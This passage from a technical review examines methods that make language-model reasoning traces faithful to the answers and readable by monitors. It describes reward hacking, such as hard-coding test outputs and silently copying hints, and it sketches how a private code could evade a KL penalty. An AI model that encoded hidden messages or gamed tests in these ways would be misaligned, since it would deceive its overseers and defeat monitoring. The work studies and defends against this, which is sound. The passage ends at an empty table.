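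Some of the loss may come from the training recipe. Leaving out the gradient through the reward raised the Markovian model's GSM8K accuracy to 62.2%, close to the unrestricted model's 63.3%, but lowered its mean over the five tasks to 62.0%. A variant that didn't standardise the rewards reached 62.8% on MMLU. Picking the best recipe for each task favours the Markovian model, since the unrestricted model had only one recipe. Even then, the Markovian model's MMLU accuracy is about six points lower.

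One possible reason is that a model can fill gaps in its trace or correct mistakes when it answers if it can see the question. Some MMLU questions are also long, and their details may not fit in 150 tokens. The multiple-choice format alone can't explain the loss, because ARC-Challenge has the same format and shows no loss.

The gains over the original model are harder to interpret. Before training, Llama scored 21.4% on MMLU, less than the 25% it would get by guessing among four options, though it surely knows more than that. Its traces often hit the token limit before reaching an answer, and on one sum of fifteen numbers it filled the whole trace with general advice about addition. Jia and Mu measured 55.3% for the same model on GSM8K with ordinary traces, close to the 57.1% it reached after Markovian training. Training probably taught the model largely to reach an answer within the token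 limit.

The method also worked on Qwen3-4B for some tasks. Accuracy rose from 13.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K and from 39.8% to 85.0% on ARC-Challenge, but only from 28.3% to 31.7% on SVAMP. On the fifteen-number sums, where Llama reached 98%, Qwen3-4B went from 0% to 0.5%.

### Corrupting the trace

To test how much each model relied on its trace, Viteri and colleagues deleted tokens, replaced characters or digits, or cut text from the front or back of the trace, at severities from 20% to 100%. The Markovian model then answered from the damaged trace alone, while the unrestricted model also saw the question. On average, the Markovian model lost 25.0 points more than the unrestricted model on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 more on SVAMP, 5.3 more on GSM8K and 4.4 more on MMLU. On the sums, it lost 1.5 points less.

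The difference is largest on science questions that a model can often answer directly and absent on sums that it probably can't do without writing them out. This fits the simplified model, in which hiding the question adds nothing when *d* is low because the unrestricted model already has to use its trace.

Much of the difference, though, is built into the comparison. At 100% severity, the unrestricted model still has the question, while the Markovian model has nothing to work from. Hiding the question guarantees that the answer depends on the trace, so the result doesn't show that training gave the model a lasting habit of using its trace. An experimenter could test for this by letting the Markovian model see the question again and then corrupting the trace.

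Wang and colleagues found that a model's answers can depend on its trace without any extra training. In *CASE*, they blocked an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B from attending to the question while it answered, though it could still see the answer options. On ARC-Easy, replacing the trace with dots then changed 61% of its answers, up from 4% without the block. With the trace intact, the block raised accuracy slightly, from 92.2% to 93.4%.

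Blocking the answer's attention to the question is a weaker restriction than deleting the question. With blocking, the network computes its internal states for the trace while it still has access to the question, so those states can carry information that the trace's words do not. After deletion, the network has to recompute the states from the words alone. Jia and colleagues' training method restricts this information even less, because it blocks attention only during the update.

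On the sums, replacing 20% of the characters in the trace eliminated about half of each model's correct answers. This result looks more like copying the last number than checking every step. A model that only copied the final total, which usually has three digits, would keep its answer with probability 0.8³, or about 51%. Viteri and colleagues conclude that the answer depends on every digit in the chain, but the trace for one of these sums contains about a hundred digits, so almost no correct answers would survive if changing any digit spoiled the answer. The 51% estimate is rough, since the trace may state the total twice, and the model may still have needed the earlier steps to write the total.

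### Giving the traces to other models

A trace that only Llama could use would be of little help to a human reader, so Viteri and colleagues gave Llama's GSM8K traces to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. As training went on, the traces made the correct answer more likely for all three models as well as for Llama. The researchers argue that GPT-2 couldn't decode a sophisticated private code, so the traces must carry their information in ordinary language.

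This is good evidence that other models can read the answer in the trace, but weaker evidence that they can follow the reasoning. The trained traces tend to end by stating the result, as the frog example does, so GPT-2 can copy "108" from the last sentence without using the division or the subtraction. Repeating the test with every statement of the final answer deleted would show whether the steps also help other models.

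In another task, the model reads 200 tokens of a Wikipedia article, writes 50 tokens, and then has to predict the article's next 100 tokens from those 50. It can't fit the whole continuation into the trace. Mistral's traces on this task became more useful to Llama as training went on, so the transfer doesn't depend entirely on copying a stated answer.

### What can pass through the bottleneck

Viteri and colleagues compare the trace to the narrow middle layer of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. All the information that reaches the answer has to pass through the trace.

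Of Jia and colleagues' three conditions, deleting the question guarantees completeness. Once the trace is fixed, the question can't affect the answer, so I(P;A|C) is zero by construction. The reward encourages sufficiency by favouring traces that make the correct answer likely. The trace is also necessary in one sense, since a model that ignored it could only guess. But this only means that the model needs information from the trace, which is little evidence of where the model did the reasoning.

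For the frog question, at least three kinds of trace could lead to the right answer. The trace could contain the working. It could contain only "108", which the network had computed while reading the question. Or it could restate the question, leaving the network to compute the answer afterwards. Suppose the model answers correctly 90% of the time directly and 98% of the time with written working, and would guess correctly 25% of the time with no information:

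| Content of the trace | Success with the question visible | Success with the question hidden |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing relevant | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| The question, restated | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Only the answer | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The working | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Hiding the question heavily penalises an irrelevant trace. But the advantage of writing out the working over restating the question is still *m* − *d*, or 0.08.

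Restating the question can't work on every task. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any computation of fixed depth can reach. It proves that a transformer can't exceed that ceiling when a restated question replaces its trace, however it was trained. In one example, the task is to find the combined effect of a long series of rearrangements of five objects. The ceiling there is no better than guessing, and small transformers that solved the task at every tested length with a trace fell to chance without it. On MATH-500 and AIME, where the ceiling is unknown, erasing the traces of open reasoning models lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points.

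A model can therefore get around the bottleneck by restating the question in its trace on easier tasks, where it could ignore the trace if it saw the question. Restating the question is not enough on tasks that need many consecutive steps, but a model has to use its trace to solve those even when it can see the question.

In one example of restatement from the Wikipedia task, the article opens by describing apoptosis, a form of programmed cell death. After training, the model's trace mostly repeats that opening in slightly shorter form. The true continuation lists changes such as cell shrinkage and DNA fragmentation. The trace mentions none of them, so the network would have to supply any knowledge of them when it predicts the text. The trace conveys the topic but not the reasoning, though the model did follow its instruction to write a compressed version.

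The opposite problem, which Wang and colleagues warn about, is that forcing the trace alone to determine the answer can produce traces that simply reveal it. Viteri and colleagues recognised this in an earlier version of their paper, noting that their conceptual argument requires the trace to be shorter than the text to be predicted. This is true for Wikipedia, with 50 tokens against 100, but not for the question-answering tasks, where a trace of 50 to 150 tokens precedes an answer of perhaps one to three. For those tasks, they relied on the observation that the model had difficulty predicting the answer without written working, which again depends on a low *d*.

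The bottleneck doesn't ensure that the text reveals the reasons for a decision either. In Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, the decision depended entirely on the rewritten application, but someone reading just one of these rewrites would not have learned that nationality was the reason.

Viteri and colleagues now claim less than they did at first. In an early version, *Markovian Agents for Informative Language Modeling*, they said the method ensured that a model able to predict future text had used its trace to understand the context. In the latest version, they say the constraint makes the trace sufficient for the answer but doesn't make it mirror the internal computation. A model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a correct justification. They think the KL penalty and the length limit make this unlikely. But a model justifying an answer it already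 had would also write a short, natural-looking solution, so neither measure does much to prevent this.

### The argument against encoded reasoning

A bottleneck could in principle encourage encoded reasoning, since the model must fit its information into a limited number of tokens. Viteri and colleagues argue that this is unlikely in practice. The KL penalty discourages text that the original model would rarely write, and gradient descent tends to find ordinary language first because the model can already use it. The transfer to GPT-2 supports their argument.

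The KL penalty does little to stop a model from encoding a short answer in its wording. Suppose the original model would use any of four wordings of a sentence equally often, all of which look natural to a reader, and the trained model uses each one to signal a different option on a multiple-choice question. Always choosing the wording that matches the answer adds ln 4, or about 1.39, to the KL divergence. If the penalty is summed over the whole trace with a weight of 0.1, this increases it by only about 0.14.

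The reward gives the model no incentive to use such a code when it can write "the answer is C". This is probably the better argument against encoded reasoning here, but it would be weaker if another part of training penalized the model for stating certain things openly.

The latest version of the method may also make a private code easier to learn, because the same weights write and read the trace, and training adjusts them for both. The gradient through the reward makes the model better at predicting answers from its own traces, whether or not they are in plain language. In the earlier version, Viteri and colleagues kept the reader frozen, so a code would have had to work with a model that had never trained on it. Three GSM8K runs with a frozen reader raised accuracy from 35.9% to between 58.2% and 69.1%. The set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison with the later 57.1%, but freezing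 the reader doesn't seem to have reduced accuracy much.

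## Blocking the direct route from question to answer during training

Markovian training closes the direct route by deleting the question before the model answers. *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, by Jia and colleagues, describes a milder method that changes only the weight update. The model still writes its trace and answer with the question in its context, a grader scores the result, and GRPO turns the scores into advantages. The finished model runs normally and still has access to the question while it answers.

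The reward is therefore still the same whether the model uses its chain-of-thought or goes directly from question to answer. If these methods make a model use its chain-of-thought, they do so by making the direct route harder to learn.

### Four changes to the update

After sampling, GRPO runs each response through the network again to work out how the weights should change. Leaving out the terms that limit the size of the change, the loss for one response is

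loss = −advantage × [log π(trace | question) + log π(answer | question, trace)]

where π is the probability that the model gives to the text. When the advantage is positive, the second term strengthens whatever helped the network produce the answer, including any habit of taking it straight from the question.

The update mask removes the question from that second term. At each position i in the answer, attention collects

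output_i = Σ_j α_ij × v_j

where v_j is the information at an earlier position j and α_ij is the share of attention it receives. The mask sets α_ij to zero for every position in the question, and the other shares grow so that they still add up to 1. Suppose an answer token gives 60% of its attention to the question, 30% to the trace and 10% to the answer so far. Under the mask, the trace gets 75% and the answer so far gets 25%, and training has to make the rewarded answer likely from those alone. One awkward consequence is that the update works with different probabilities from the ones the model had when it sampled the response, because it could see the question then.

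The gradient mask avoids this by leaving all the numbers as they were:

output_i = Σ_j in trace or answer (α_ij × v_j) + stop(Σ_j in question (α_ij × v_j))

Here "stop" keeps the value of the second sum but treats it as a constant when training calculates how to change the weights. The network still uses the question, but training no longer strengthens the connection it uses to do so.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) used gradient masking earlier, in *Gradient Routing*, to control where in a network learning takes place. They trained a 303-million-parameter language model and restricted what it learned from the word "California" to a single dimension of its internal state in the middle layers. After training, that dimension was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not restricted the learning for those words. Masking gradients on a few cases can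 therefore affect related ones. Jia and colleagues divide the learning by position in the text rather than by part of the network.

Their third method, the CoT gradient, takes this division furthest. The full weight change is a sum of contributions from the network's computation at every position:

full gradient = G_question + G_trace + G_answer

The CoT gradient keeps only G_trace and, like the gradient mask, leaves the computation unchanged. The model learns from its rewards only through what it computes while writing the trace. But the same weights process every position, so this learning also changes how the model reads questions and writes answers.

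In an experiment on moral argument, *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) did roughly the reverse, leaving the model's thinking tokens out of the update so that only the answer was trained directly. The answers then repeated less of the thinking, which the paper attributes to changes that spill over through the shared weights. The paper accepts that shared wording is weak evidence that the answer depends on the thinking, but warns that masking the thinking tokens in this way could separate the stated justification from the verdict.

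FACT, the last of the four, disturbs the question instead of hiding it. It works on the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the question's tokens at the network's input:

disturbed embedding = embedding + ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

The method shifts each number representing the question by a small amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the loss, then trains the model on the altered question. It leaves the words of the trace intact, so a model that takes its answer from the trace should be affected less than one that takes it from the question. Jia and colleagues set ε to 0.05 for models with 1 and 4 billion parameters and to 0.2 for a model with 12 billion.

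None of the four interventions rewards a trace for specific content, so they probably affect what the model writes indirectly. A model that gets less practice at taking answers from the question will be right less often when the trace doesn't contain what it needs. Responses whose traces do contain it then earn more reward than the group's average, and GRPO reinforces them. In the simplified model, the interventions limit the growth of *d* while leaving *m* free to rise. They can do much less if pretraining has already made *d* high.

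### The cost in compute

The two masks require a lot of computing resources on long texts. Attention compares each token with the others, so the full table of attention shares has about s² entries for a text of s tokens. Efficient software avoids storing this table, but applying the masks requires manipulating it, so they work poorly with such software.

In the arithmetic experiment, a question and its response could total at most 1,024 tokens, so the attention matrix for each head in each layer had up to about a million entries. In the competition mathematics experiment, the limit was 11,024 tokens, which raised this to about 122 million entries. Jia and colleagues found both masks infeasible at that length and left them out of that experiment.

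The CoT gradient and FACT scale better. FACT first calculates a gradient to find the worst disturbance, then a second one to train on, so its update takes roughly twice the compute, though sampling takes the same amount as before. The CoT gradient doesn't need this extra step, but both methods complicate the training code and may interact with the architecture and the optimizer.

### Measuring the two routes

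To check whether the interventions had moved computation onto the trace, Jia and colleagues needed measures that work without a planted hint. For completeness and necessity they mainly use gradients. In outline, the sensitivity of the answer to one token is the size of

∂ log P(answer | question, trace) ÷ ∂(representation of the token)

Grad-DE (for "direct effect") applies this idea to the question, and Grad-Nec applies it to the trace. A model that uses its trace should have a low Grad-DE and a high Grad-Nec.

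A more obvious measure is the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the question or the trace is hidden. This becomes unstable once training has made a model nearly certain of its answers. Suppose two models each give their answer a probability of 0.9999, and hiding the question makes each switch to a different answer. If the probability of the original answer falls to 0.01 in the first model and 0.000001 in the second, the divergences are about 4.6 and 13.8. The second score is three times the first, although the direct route decided the answer in both cases. On a model trained for code repair, Jia and colleagues found that the divergence depended strongly and irregularly on how certain the model was, while Grad-DE varied more smoothly.

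Divergence can even rank two models in the wrong order when it is used to measure whether a trace is necessary. One version, useful when the weights of the model under study aren't available, removes the trace and measures how much an outside reference model's prediction changes. Suppose the question is 17 + 26 and a hint in the prompt gives 53. Model A does the sum in its trace and answers 43 because of it. The reference model can do the sum unaided, so removing the trace changes its prediction little and A gets a low score. Model B copies 53 from the hint and writes a false calculation to match. The reference model predicts 53 with the false calculation and 43 without it, so B gets a high score, although only A used its trace. Jia and colleagues warn of both errors and treat the measure as auxiliary.

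The gradient measures are also limited because they describe only the effect of very small changes. A slight change in a token's representation might not affect a model's answer, even if replacing the token with a different number would. In addition, FACT trains a model to give the same answer despite small disturbances of the question, which is nearly what Grad-DE tests, so a low Grad-DE after FACT is weak evidence of any broader change in the model.

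### Hinted arithmetic

In the first experiment, Jia and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on school-style mathematics problems. Each prompt contained a hint about the answer, and 75% of the hints were right. A model that always copies the hint scores about 75% without doing any mathematics, whether or not its trace mentions the hint.

Under ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong hints, while the share of its traces that mentioned the hint stayed low and unstable. Its accuracy levelled off near 75%. A model this small can easily copy hints. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar deliberately used GRPO to produce a Gemma 3 model of the same size that exploits hints without mentioning them. It scored 98% on multiple-choice questions with hints and 38% without them, and it made up plausible reasoning for its answers.

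All four interventions made traces mention the hint substantially more often. Under most of them, accuracy stayed near 75%, so the models were still copying the hint. The CoT gradient was a partial exception, with clearly higher accuracy on problems where the hint was wrong. A model that solved every problem with a right hint and a fifth of those with a wrong hint would have an overall accuracy of 80%.

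Jia and colleagues used a crude measure of mentioning, counting a trace as mentioning the hint if it contained the hinted value. A model that works out the answer itself will also write that value when the hint is right. When the hint is wrong, a trace that ends "so the answer is 53" counts even if it presents 53 as the result of a calculation. A rise in this rate shows that the answer appears in the trace more often, which is closer to sufficiency than to an admission that the model used a hint.

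Other studies have run into the same difficulty. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied several classifiers to 10,276 hinted answers. Its pattern matcher looked for a mention of the hint, while its independent judge, Claude Sonnet 4, assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The paper argues that the resulting faithfulness rate depends heavily on the choice of classifier. Zaman and Srivastava (2026) point out the opposite mistake in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, noting that the absence of hint words doesn't by itself prove that a trace is unfaithful.

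Jia and colleagues therefore also tested for cause. They changed the hint's value in the question, or in the trace, by flipping its sign, doubling it or replacing it with a random number. They then measured how far each change moved the model's predicted answer, and combined the two shifts:

(shift from the trace − shift from the question) ÷ (shift from the trace + shift from the question)

If changing the trace moves the prediction by 0.6 and changing the question moves it by 0.2, the score is 0.5. A negative score means the question affects the prediction more than the trace does.

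Ordinary training pushed this score increasingly below zero. The CoT gradient and the two masks kept it near or above zero for all three kinds of change, while FACT improved it less consistently. This is the study's best evidence that the interventions affected reliance on the trace as well as its wording. But the effect could be modest, since at a score of zero, changing the question still moved the answer as much as changing the trace did. The gradient measures shifted in a consistent direction, with the interventions lowering Grad-DE and raising Grad-Nec compared with ordinary training, most clearly for the CoT gradient.

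### Hard-coded answers in code repair

Unlike a hint, which is artificial, the next shortcut Jia and colleagues used came from programming, where developers have seen models cheat in this way. They gave Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters a faulty program and a list of tests, and rewarded them for passing those tests. They kept a second set of tests hidden from the models.

One of the published programs is supposed to check whether a small grid of symbols appears inside a larger one, but it reads the wrong rows and stops its loops too early. The prompt gives eight tests with their expected outputs and an instruction not to hard-code them. A model can repair the program or write a lookup table that returns the expected "Yes" or "No" for each of the eight test inputs.

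The models learned to write lookup tables under every method. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the pass rate on the visible tests quickly approached 100%, while on the hidden tests it levelled off at around 32%. None of the interventions made the model better at fixing programs. They differed in whether the table also appeared in the trace:

| Training | Hinted value in the trace (arithmetic) | Lookup table in the trace (code) |
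|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Seldom | Almost never |
| Update mask | Much more often | Much more often |
| Gradient mask | Much more often | Almost never |
| CoT gradient | Much more often | Much more often, and most steadily |
| FACT | Much more often | Much more often |

Besides using pattern matching, Jia and colleagues had a language model judge whether each trace revealed the shortcut, and the results showed the same trend. Among the responses that cheated, the CoT gradient brought the disclosure rate close to 100%. The methods ranked in the same order on the 12-billion-parameter model.

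The gradient mask stops the model from getting better at reading the question while it writes its answer, but a pretrained model can already copy text from its prompt. This model had to learn to start writing a table, and the gradient mask may have failed because the model could still learn that at the answer's own positions. The CoT gradient excludes those positions, so the model has to learn the habit in the trace. The update mask hides the test cases, so a table can hardly become likely in the answer unless the trace already contains it. Jia and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it fits the pattern in the table of results. It also fits the gradient mask's success in arithmetic if the 1-billion-parameter model was still learning when to trust a hint.

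"Disclosure" overstates what these traces contain. In the published example, the ordinarily trained model writes at length about unhandled inputs, proposes a sliding window to compare the grids, and then answers with a lookup table. The traces from the three successful methods contain the table itself, introduced as "a corrected version" of the program, but the model never says in them that it is about to cheat. It seems to have drafted its answer in the trace and then copied it out. This makes the trace sufficient, and perhaps necessary, for producing the answer, but the model is no more candid about its reasons.

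In this task, a reader learns little from the draft because the final program shows the same table. The result matters more for tasks where the output doesn't reveal the shortcut. For example, a wrong number copied from a hint looks the same as one from a failed calculation, and a draft of it in the trace would look the same either way.

### Training without hints

In both of these experiments, the shortcut was present during training. A developer usually won't know in advance which shortcuts a model will find, so a method that works only on shortcuts seen in training is of limited use. For a harder test, Jia and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on DAPO-Math-17K, a large set of mathematics problems, with no hints. One copy had ordinary training and the other had the CoT gradient. The researchers then inserted wrong hints into the prompts of 1,000 new problems.

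Without hints, the two models were equally accurate throughout training, so the CoT gradient did not visibly reduce accuracy at this scale. This is encouraging compared with the 13-point drop on MMLU under Markovian training, though the tasks differ and written working matters more in mathematics.

The two models also followed wrong hints about equally often, but their traces differed when they did. Jia and colleagues distinguish implicit mentions, in which the hint's influence is visible from its value, from explicit ones. Both kinds became rarer during ordinary training. With the CoT gradient, implicit mentions rose to about 90% of the responses that followed a hint, and explicit mentions stayed stable.

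The reward did not depend on hints, so the decline under ordinary training was a side effect. The CoT gradient prevented this decline without any examples of good disclosure, whereas Turpin and colleagues first had to fine-tune their model on edited acknowledgements.

The 90% figure warrants the same caution as the arithmetic result, because when a model gives the hinted value as its answer, its trace will contain that value whenever it states a conclusion before answering. The rate of explicit mentions better indicates whether a reader would learn about the hint, and the CoT gradient preserved that rate without raising it much.

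The structural measures moved in the same direction. With the CoT gradient, the trace left less uncertainty about the answer, Grad-DE fell steadily, and Grad-Nec rose. These differences held among the responses that followed a hint. But the clearest behavioural difference is in transparency. Given a wrong hint, the two models would have produced wrong answers about equally often.

### Information that travels with the trace

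Even if the direct route from question to answer were completely blocked, the answer wouldn't have to depend on the trace's words, because the network's internal states at the trace's positions can also carry information about the question. The update mask doesn't block this indirect route.

A surprising amount of information can still pass indirectly, through the model's internal states for the text in between. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) studies software that saves time by storing a model's internal states for a passage and reusing them in another prompt. In one test, a name appeared before the passage when the model computed the states, but not in the passage itself. After the researchers moved the states into a new prompt without the name, the model still reproduced it in 35 of 100 cases.

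A model's internal states can also be a better guide to the answer than its written reasoning. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B solve grade-school problems with a written trace. They then copied the internal state from a single token of that trace into a second run, where the model had to answer the same problem immediately. Without a copied state, the model got 8.7% of the problems right when answering immediately. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one copied state led it to the right answer. These included nearly all of the roughly 200 problems on which the written trace had gone wrong.

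That figure overstates how well the states work, because each problem allowed many attempts and only one had to succeed. Individual attempts typically succeeded less than a third of the time. The model could also write out new reasoning after the insertion. States from the first quarter of the trace succeeded more often (33.6%) than states from the last quarter (22.0%), which would be strange if they mainly stored results. Many of the insertions probably just restarted the model's reasoning. Still, when Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the successful states with random ones of the same size, only 20.7% of the insertions still worked, so the content of the states mattered.

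This means that Jia and colleagues' methods could in principle train a model to rely on its internal states at the trace's positions while the words there express something else. Their sufficiency results are evidence against this, since the traces became better at determining the answer, but they don't rule out a mixture in which the words express the conclusion and the states contain the reasons for it.

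### The route that stays open

The masks and disturbances are applied only during training. At deployment, the answer tokens can attend to the question again, so the model can use the direct route. Whether it still relies on the trace will depend on how strong the direct route was to begin with. The models in these experiments had between 1 and 12 billion parameters, and a frontier model can answer many more questions directly. On those questions, an update that stops reinforcing the direct route may leave it fully usable. Later training without the intervention could also strengthen the direct route again, because the reward never favoured using the trace.

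A developer could keep the block in place at deployment, as Wang and colleagues do in *CASE*. On one benchmark, their full method raised the average time per question from 3.14 to 4.55 seconds. A natural next experiment would be to combine their mask with the CoT gradient.

But a permanent block isn't complete either. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on yes/no questions and masked the entire question from its answers, accuracy was 71.4%, about the same as without a mask. Changing the question while keeping the words of the trace altered 65% of the answers, compared with 23% without a mask. They attribute the rise to the model being unable to see the statement it has to judge. But random guessing would change only about half of the answers, so some information about the new question may have reached the answer through the states at the trace's positions.

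## Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

Jia and colleagues' interventions change what a model learns from its reward, but a model that ignores its trace still gets as much reward as one that uses it. A developer could instead change the reward itself, as Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) do in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*. They reward a model when its trace makes its own output easier to predict. A model that takes its answer straight from the question gets none of this reward, because its answer is equally likely whichever trace comes before it.

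### Comparing traces for the same question

GRPO already samples a group of responses to each question, and the new reward compares the traces within that group:

reward = ln π(output | question, its own trace) − ln [the average of π(output | question, trace) over the group's traces]

Suppose a group has two traces. The first response's output has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after the other one. The average is 0.5, so the reward is ln 0.9 − ln 0.5, or about 0.59 nats (the unit of information based on natural logarithms). If the output has a probability of 0.5 after both traces, the reward is zero. Averaged over many responses, the reward estimates the mutual information I(A;C|P), which is how much the trace reduces uncertainty about the output once the question is known. Anwar and colleagues also divide the reward by the length of the output, so that a model can't increase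 its reward just by writing longer outputs.

Like a small swap test, the second term replaces the model's own trace with other traces, keeps the question the same, and measures how much less likely the output becomes. A high reward therefore means that the output depends on which trace the model wrote. This comes closer to showing that the trace is necessary than a count of mentions or a monitor's score does, although a single sentence stating the answer could account for the entire drop in likelihood.

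The reward is also zero when every trace leads to the same answer, even if the model used each one. Suppose the model works through a hard problem in both traces, reaches 149 each time, and gives that answer a probability of 0.99 after either trace. The average is also 0.99, so both responses get zero reward. The model may have been unable to find 149 without reasoning, but swapping one good trace for another doesn't change the answer's probability, so the reward is the same as for a model that knew the answer all along.

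This makes the reward conflict slightly with accuracy. A model that reasons to A on half of its attempts and B on the other half can get a reward of about 0.69 nats per attempt, while a model that always reasons to the right answer gets none. The problem should be smaller for programs and written explanations, because the reward depends on the whole output, and the wording varies even when the conclusion doesn't.

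A trace that predicts the output needn't help a monitor either. If Y is the property a monitor looks for, such as whether a program hard-codes its answers, then

I(A;C|P) = I(Y;C|P) + I(A;C|P,Y)

The information a trace carries about the output consists of information about the property being monitored and information about everything else in the output. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the trace can raise an ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 × I(Y;C|P)), where I(Y;C|P) is the information the trace carries about the property. If that is 0.02 nats, the gain is at most 20 percentage points. A model could raise the total by writing traces that predict only the variable names in its program, which would not improve the monitor's accuracy.

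The first experiments used three tasks with faulty graders. One grader checked Python programs against two tests that the model could see, one accepted any negative number as the answer to a math problem, and one accepted any formal statement of a theorem that compiled, even an empty one. The researchers combined the mutual-information reward with the task reward and a reward from a model that read the traces. The model never learned to exploit the math grader, gradually stopped exploiting the Python grader, and exploited the theorem grader less than without the new reward.

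A judge also scored the traces from 0 to 4 on how much of the necessary reasoning they contained. With all three rewards, the score was 2.60 on Python and 2.47 on theorems, compared with 0.81 and 0.98 under the task reward alone. On mathematics it was 3.33, but it was already 3.27 without the mutual-information reward.

### Weak traces and private codes

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, the study that compressed GPT-OSS-120B's traces, Anwar and colleagues applied the reward in a separate stage of training that uses no correct answers and no monitor. This stage also changes the method in two ways.

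The first change caps the rewards in each group at the 75th percentile to focus training on the least informative traces. Suppose four traces receive rewards of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 2.0 nats, and the cap is 0.6. Without the cap, their advantages would be about −0.95, −0.55, −0.16 and +1.66, so training would favour only the last trace. With the cap, they are −1.51, −0.30, +0.90 and +0.90. Training now discourages the worst trace more strongly, and making an already informative trace more informative earns no extra reward.

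The second change discourages private codes. A model could raise its reward by giving its traces new meanings that only it understands, so the method limits how far the model may change the outputs it gives after any particular trace. It measures the change with the chi-squared divergence:

divergence = Σ (new probability² ÷ old probability) − 1

The code described earlier, which could evade the KL penalty in Markovian training, uses four natural wordings of a sentence to signal four different options. If the original model considered the options equally likely after any of these wordings, adopting the code would raise the probability of the signaled option from 0.25 to 1. The divergence would be 1 ÷ 0.25 − 1 = 3, while the experiments allowed an average of between 0.4 and 1. This constraint therefore discourages reading the code much more strongly than the KL penalty discouraged writing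 it. A small or rarely used code might still fit within the limit, which applies only on average.

The mutual-information reward changes the model only through the trace's tokens, much as in Jia and colleagues' CoT gradient, and the constraint changes it only through the output's tokens.

Removing the constraint lowered accuracy on GPQA from 46.6% to 27.4% and made the average trace nearly four times as long. The judge also rated the traces as less monitorable.

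### Recovery after compression

On GPQA-Diamond, training with the new reward raised the compressed model's average monitorability score from 3.480 to 3.657. Anwar and colleagues calculate that the model regained 56.3% of the monitorability it had lost and kept 80.2% of its token savings. With a tighter limit on divergence, it regained 39.4% and kept 85.0%. Although the training questions all came from GPQA, the model also regained 42.4% of the lost monitorability on MMLU-Pro and 23.6% on AIME.

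Accuracy recovered less. Compression had lowered AIME accuracy by 19 points, and the new training restored about five of them. But the training also raised GPQA accuracy from 44.3% to 46.6%.

Longer traces might explain much of this recovery. As a control, the researchers trained a model with a reward for every token in the trace, and in this experiment it did about as well as the model trained with the mutual-information reward. They also compared traces of similar length, between 202 and 442 tokens. Among these, the compressed model scored 3.40 and the recovered model scored 3.50, a gain of 0.10, compared with 0.18 over all traces.

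The length control did much worse on a Python task. There the starting model had learned to write programs that hard-coded the expected outputs, after traces that described a general solution. The researchers chose versions of the control whose traces were about as long as those from the new method:

| | Starting model | Mutual-information reward | Length reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average trace, in tokens | 53 | 237 | 233 |
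| Programs that passed all tests | 11.2% | 48.6% | 26.5% |
| Hard-coded programs the monitor flagged | 1.4% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Other programs the monitor flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

The new reward changed what the model did as well as what it wrote. Anwar and colleagues call the change "revelation" when the model keeps the same behaviour but discloses it in the trace, and "replacement" when both its reasoning and its behaviour change. The reward does not distinguish between the two. In the Python task, most of the change was replacement, since the share of hard-coded programs fell from 86.3% to 26.6%.

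To test whether the improvement came from the traces or from the model reading them, the researchers gave the recovered model's traces to the starting model and had it write the programs. Its programs passed all the tests 47.6% of the time, compared with 12.0% when it used its own traces and 48.2% when the recovered model used the same traces. The starting model could therefore already follow a good trace, and nearly all of the improvement came from writing better ones. Some of the improvement may be due to copying, because about a third of the recovered model's traces contained a copy of the program.

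### Where reliance rose and where it did not

Compression had barely changed the density of consequential spans, the stretches of text that clearly shift the chance of the final answer. After the new training with the looser limit on divergence, this density rose on GPQA-Diamond from 26.4% to 30.7%. The share of traces with at least one such span rose from 37.4% to 41.9%, its level before compression. The tighter limit produced a slightly higher density, 32.5%. All of the uncertainty ranges overlap, so these increases could be due to chance.

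In uncompressed models, the new training mostly added text. On Scruples, the share of GPT-OSS-20B's traces with a consequential span rose from 24% to 32% when the prompt contained a biasing cue. But the traces more than doubled in length, and the density of consequential spans fell from 8.6% to 5.9%.

Anwar and colleagues also used Yu and colleagues' measure of causal importance, which relies on cutting reasoning traces short. They applied it to one property of the output, such as whether a program is correct, hard-coded or otherwise wrong. Average causal importance rose from 0.022 to 0.135 nats on the Python task, and from 0.034 to 0.094 nats on a customer-support task where the starting model had learned to deny product defects.

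The starting model scored low on the Python task, even though it used the recovered model's traces well. Cutting its own traces short made little difference because they contained little that affected the kind of program it wrote. A low score therefore shows that a model didn't need the trace it had, but not whether it would use a better one.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation and tested it on three benchmarks of harmful requests. Causal importance did not rise, but a monitor could better predict from part of a trace whether the response would be unsafe. The monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses) rose from 63.8% to 74.6% on HarmBench and by about five points on each of the other two benchmarks. The traces also became shorter. Rewarding length instead made the predictions worse on all three benchmarks.

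After training, these traces predicted the response better, but their measured effect on whether it was safe had not increased. The starting model often wrote a plan to comply with a harmful request and then refused it. On HarmBench, the share of partial traces preceding a safe response that contained such a plan fell from 68.8% to 23.6% after training. It fell by only five to seven percentage points on the other two benchmarks. A model may decide whether to refuse from the request alone. If so, the training would mainly have removed false statements about a decision already made. The reward can still rise in such cases because it scores the full wording of the response, while the causal measure tracks only whether the response is safe.

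Copying the answer into the trace is the obvious way to increase the reward cheaply. To find out how well it pays, Anwar and colleagues altered traces for 50 GPQA questions and scored the same outputs after each version, in thousandths of a nat per output token:

| Trace | Score |
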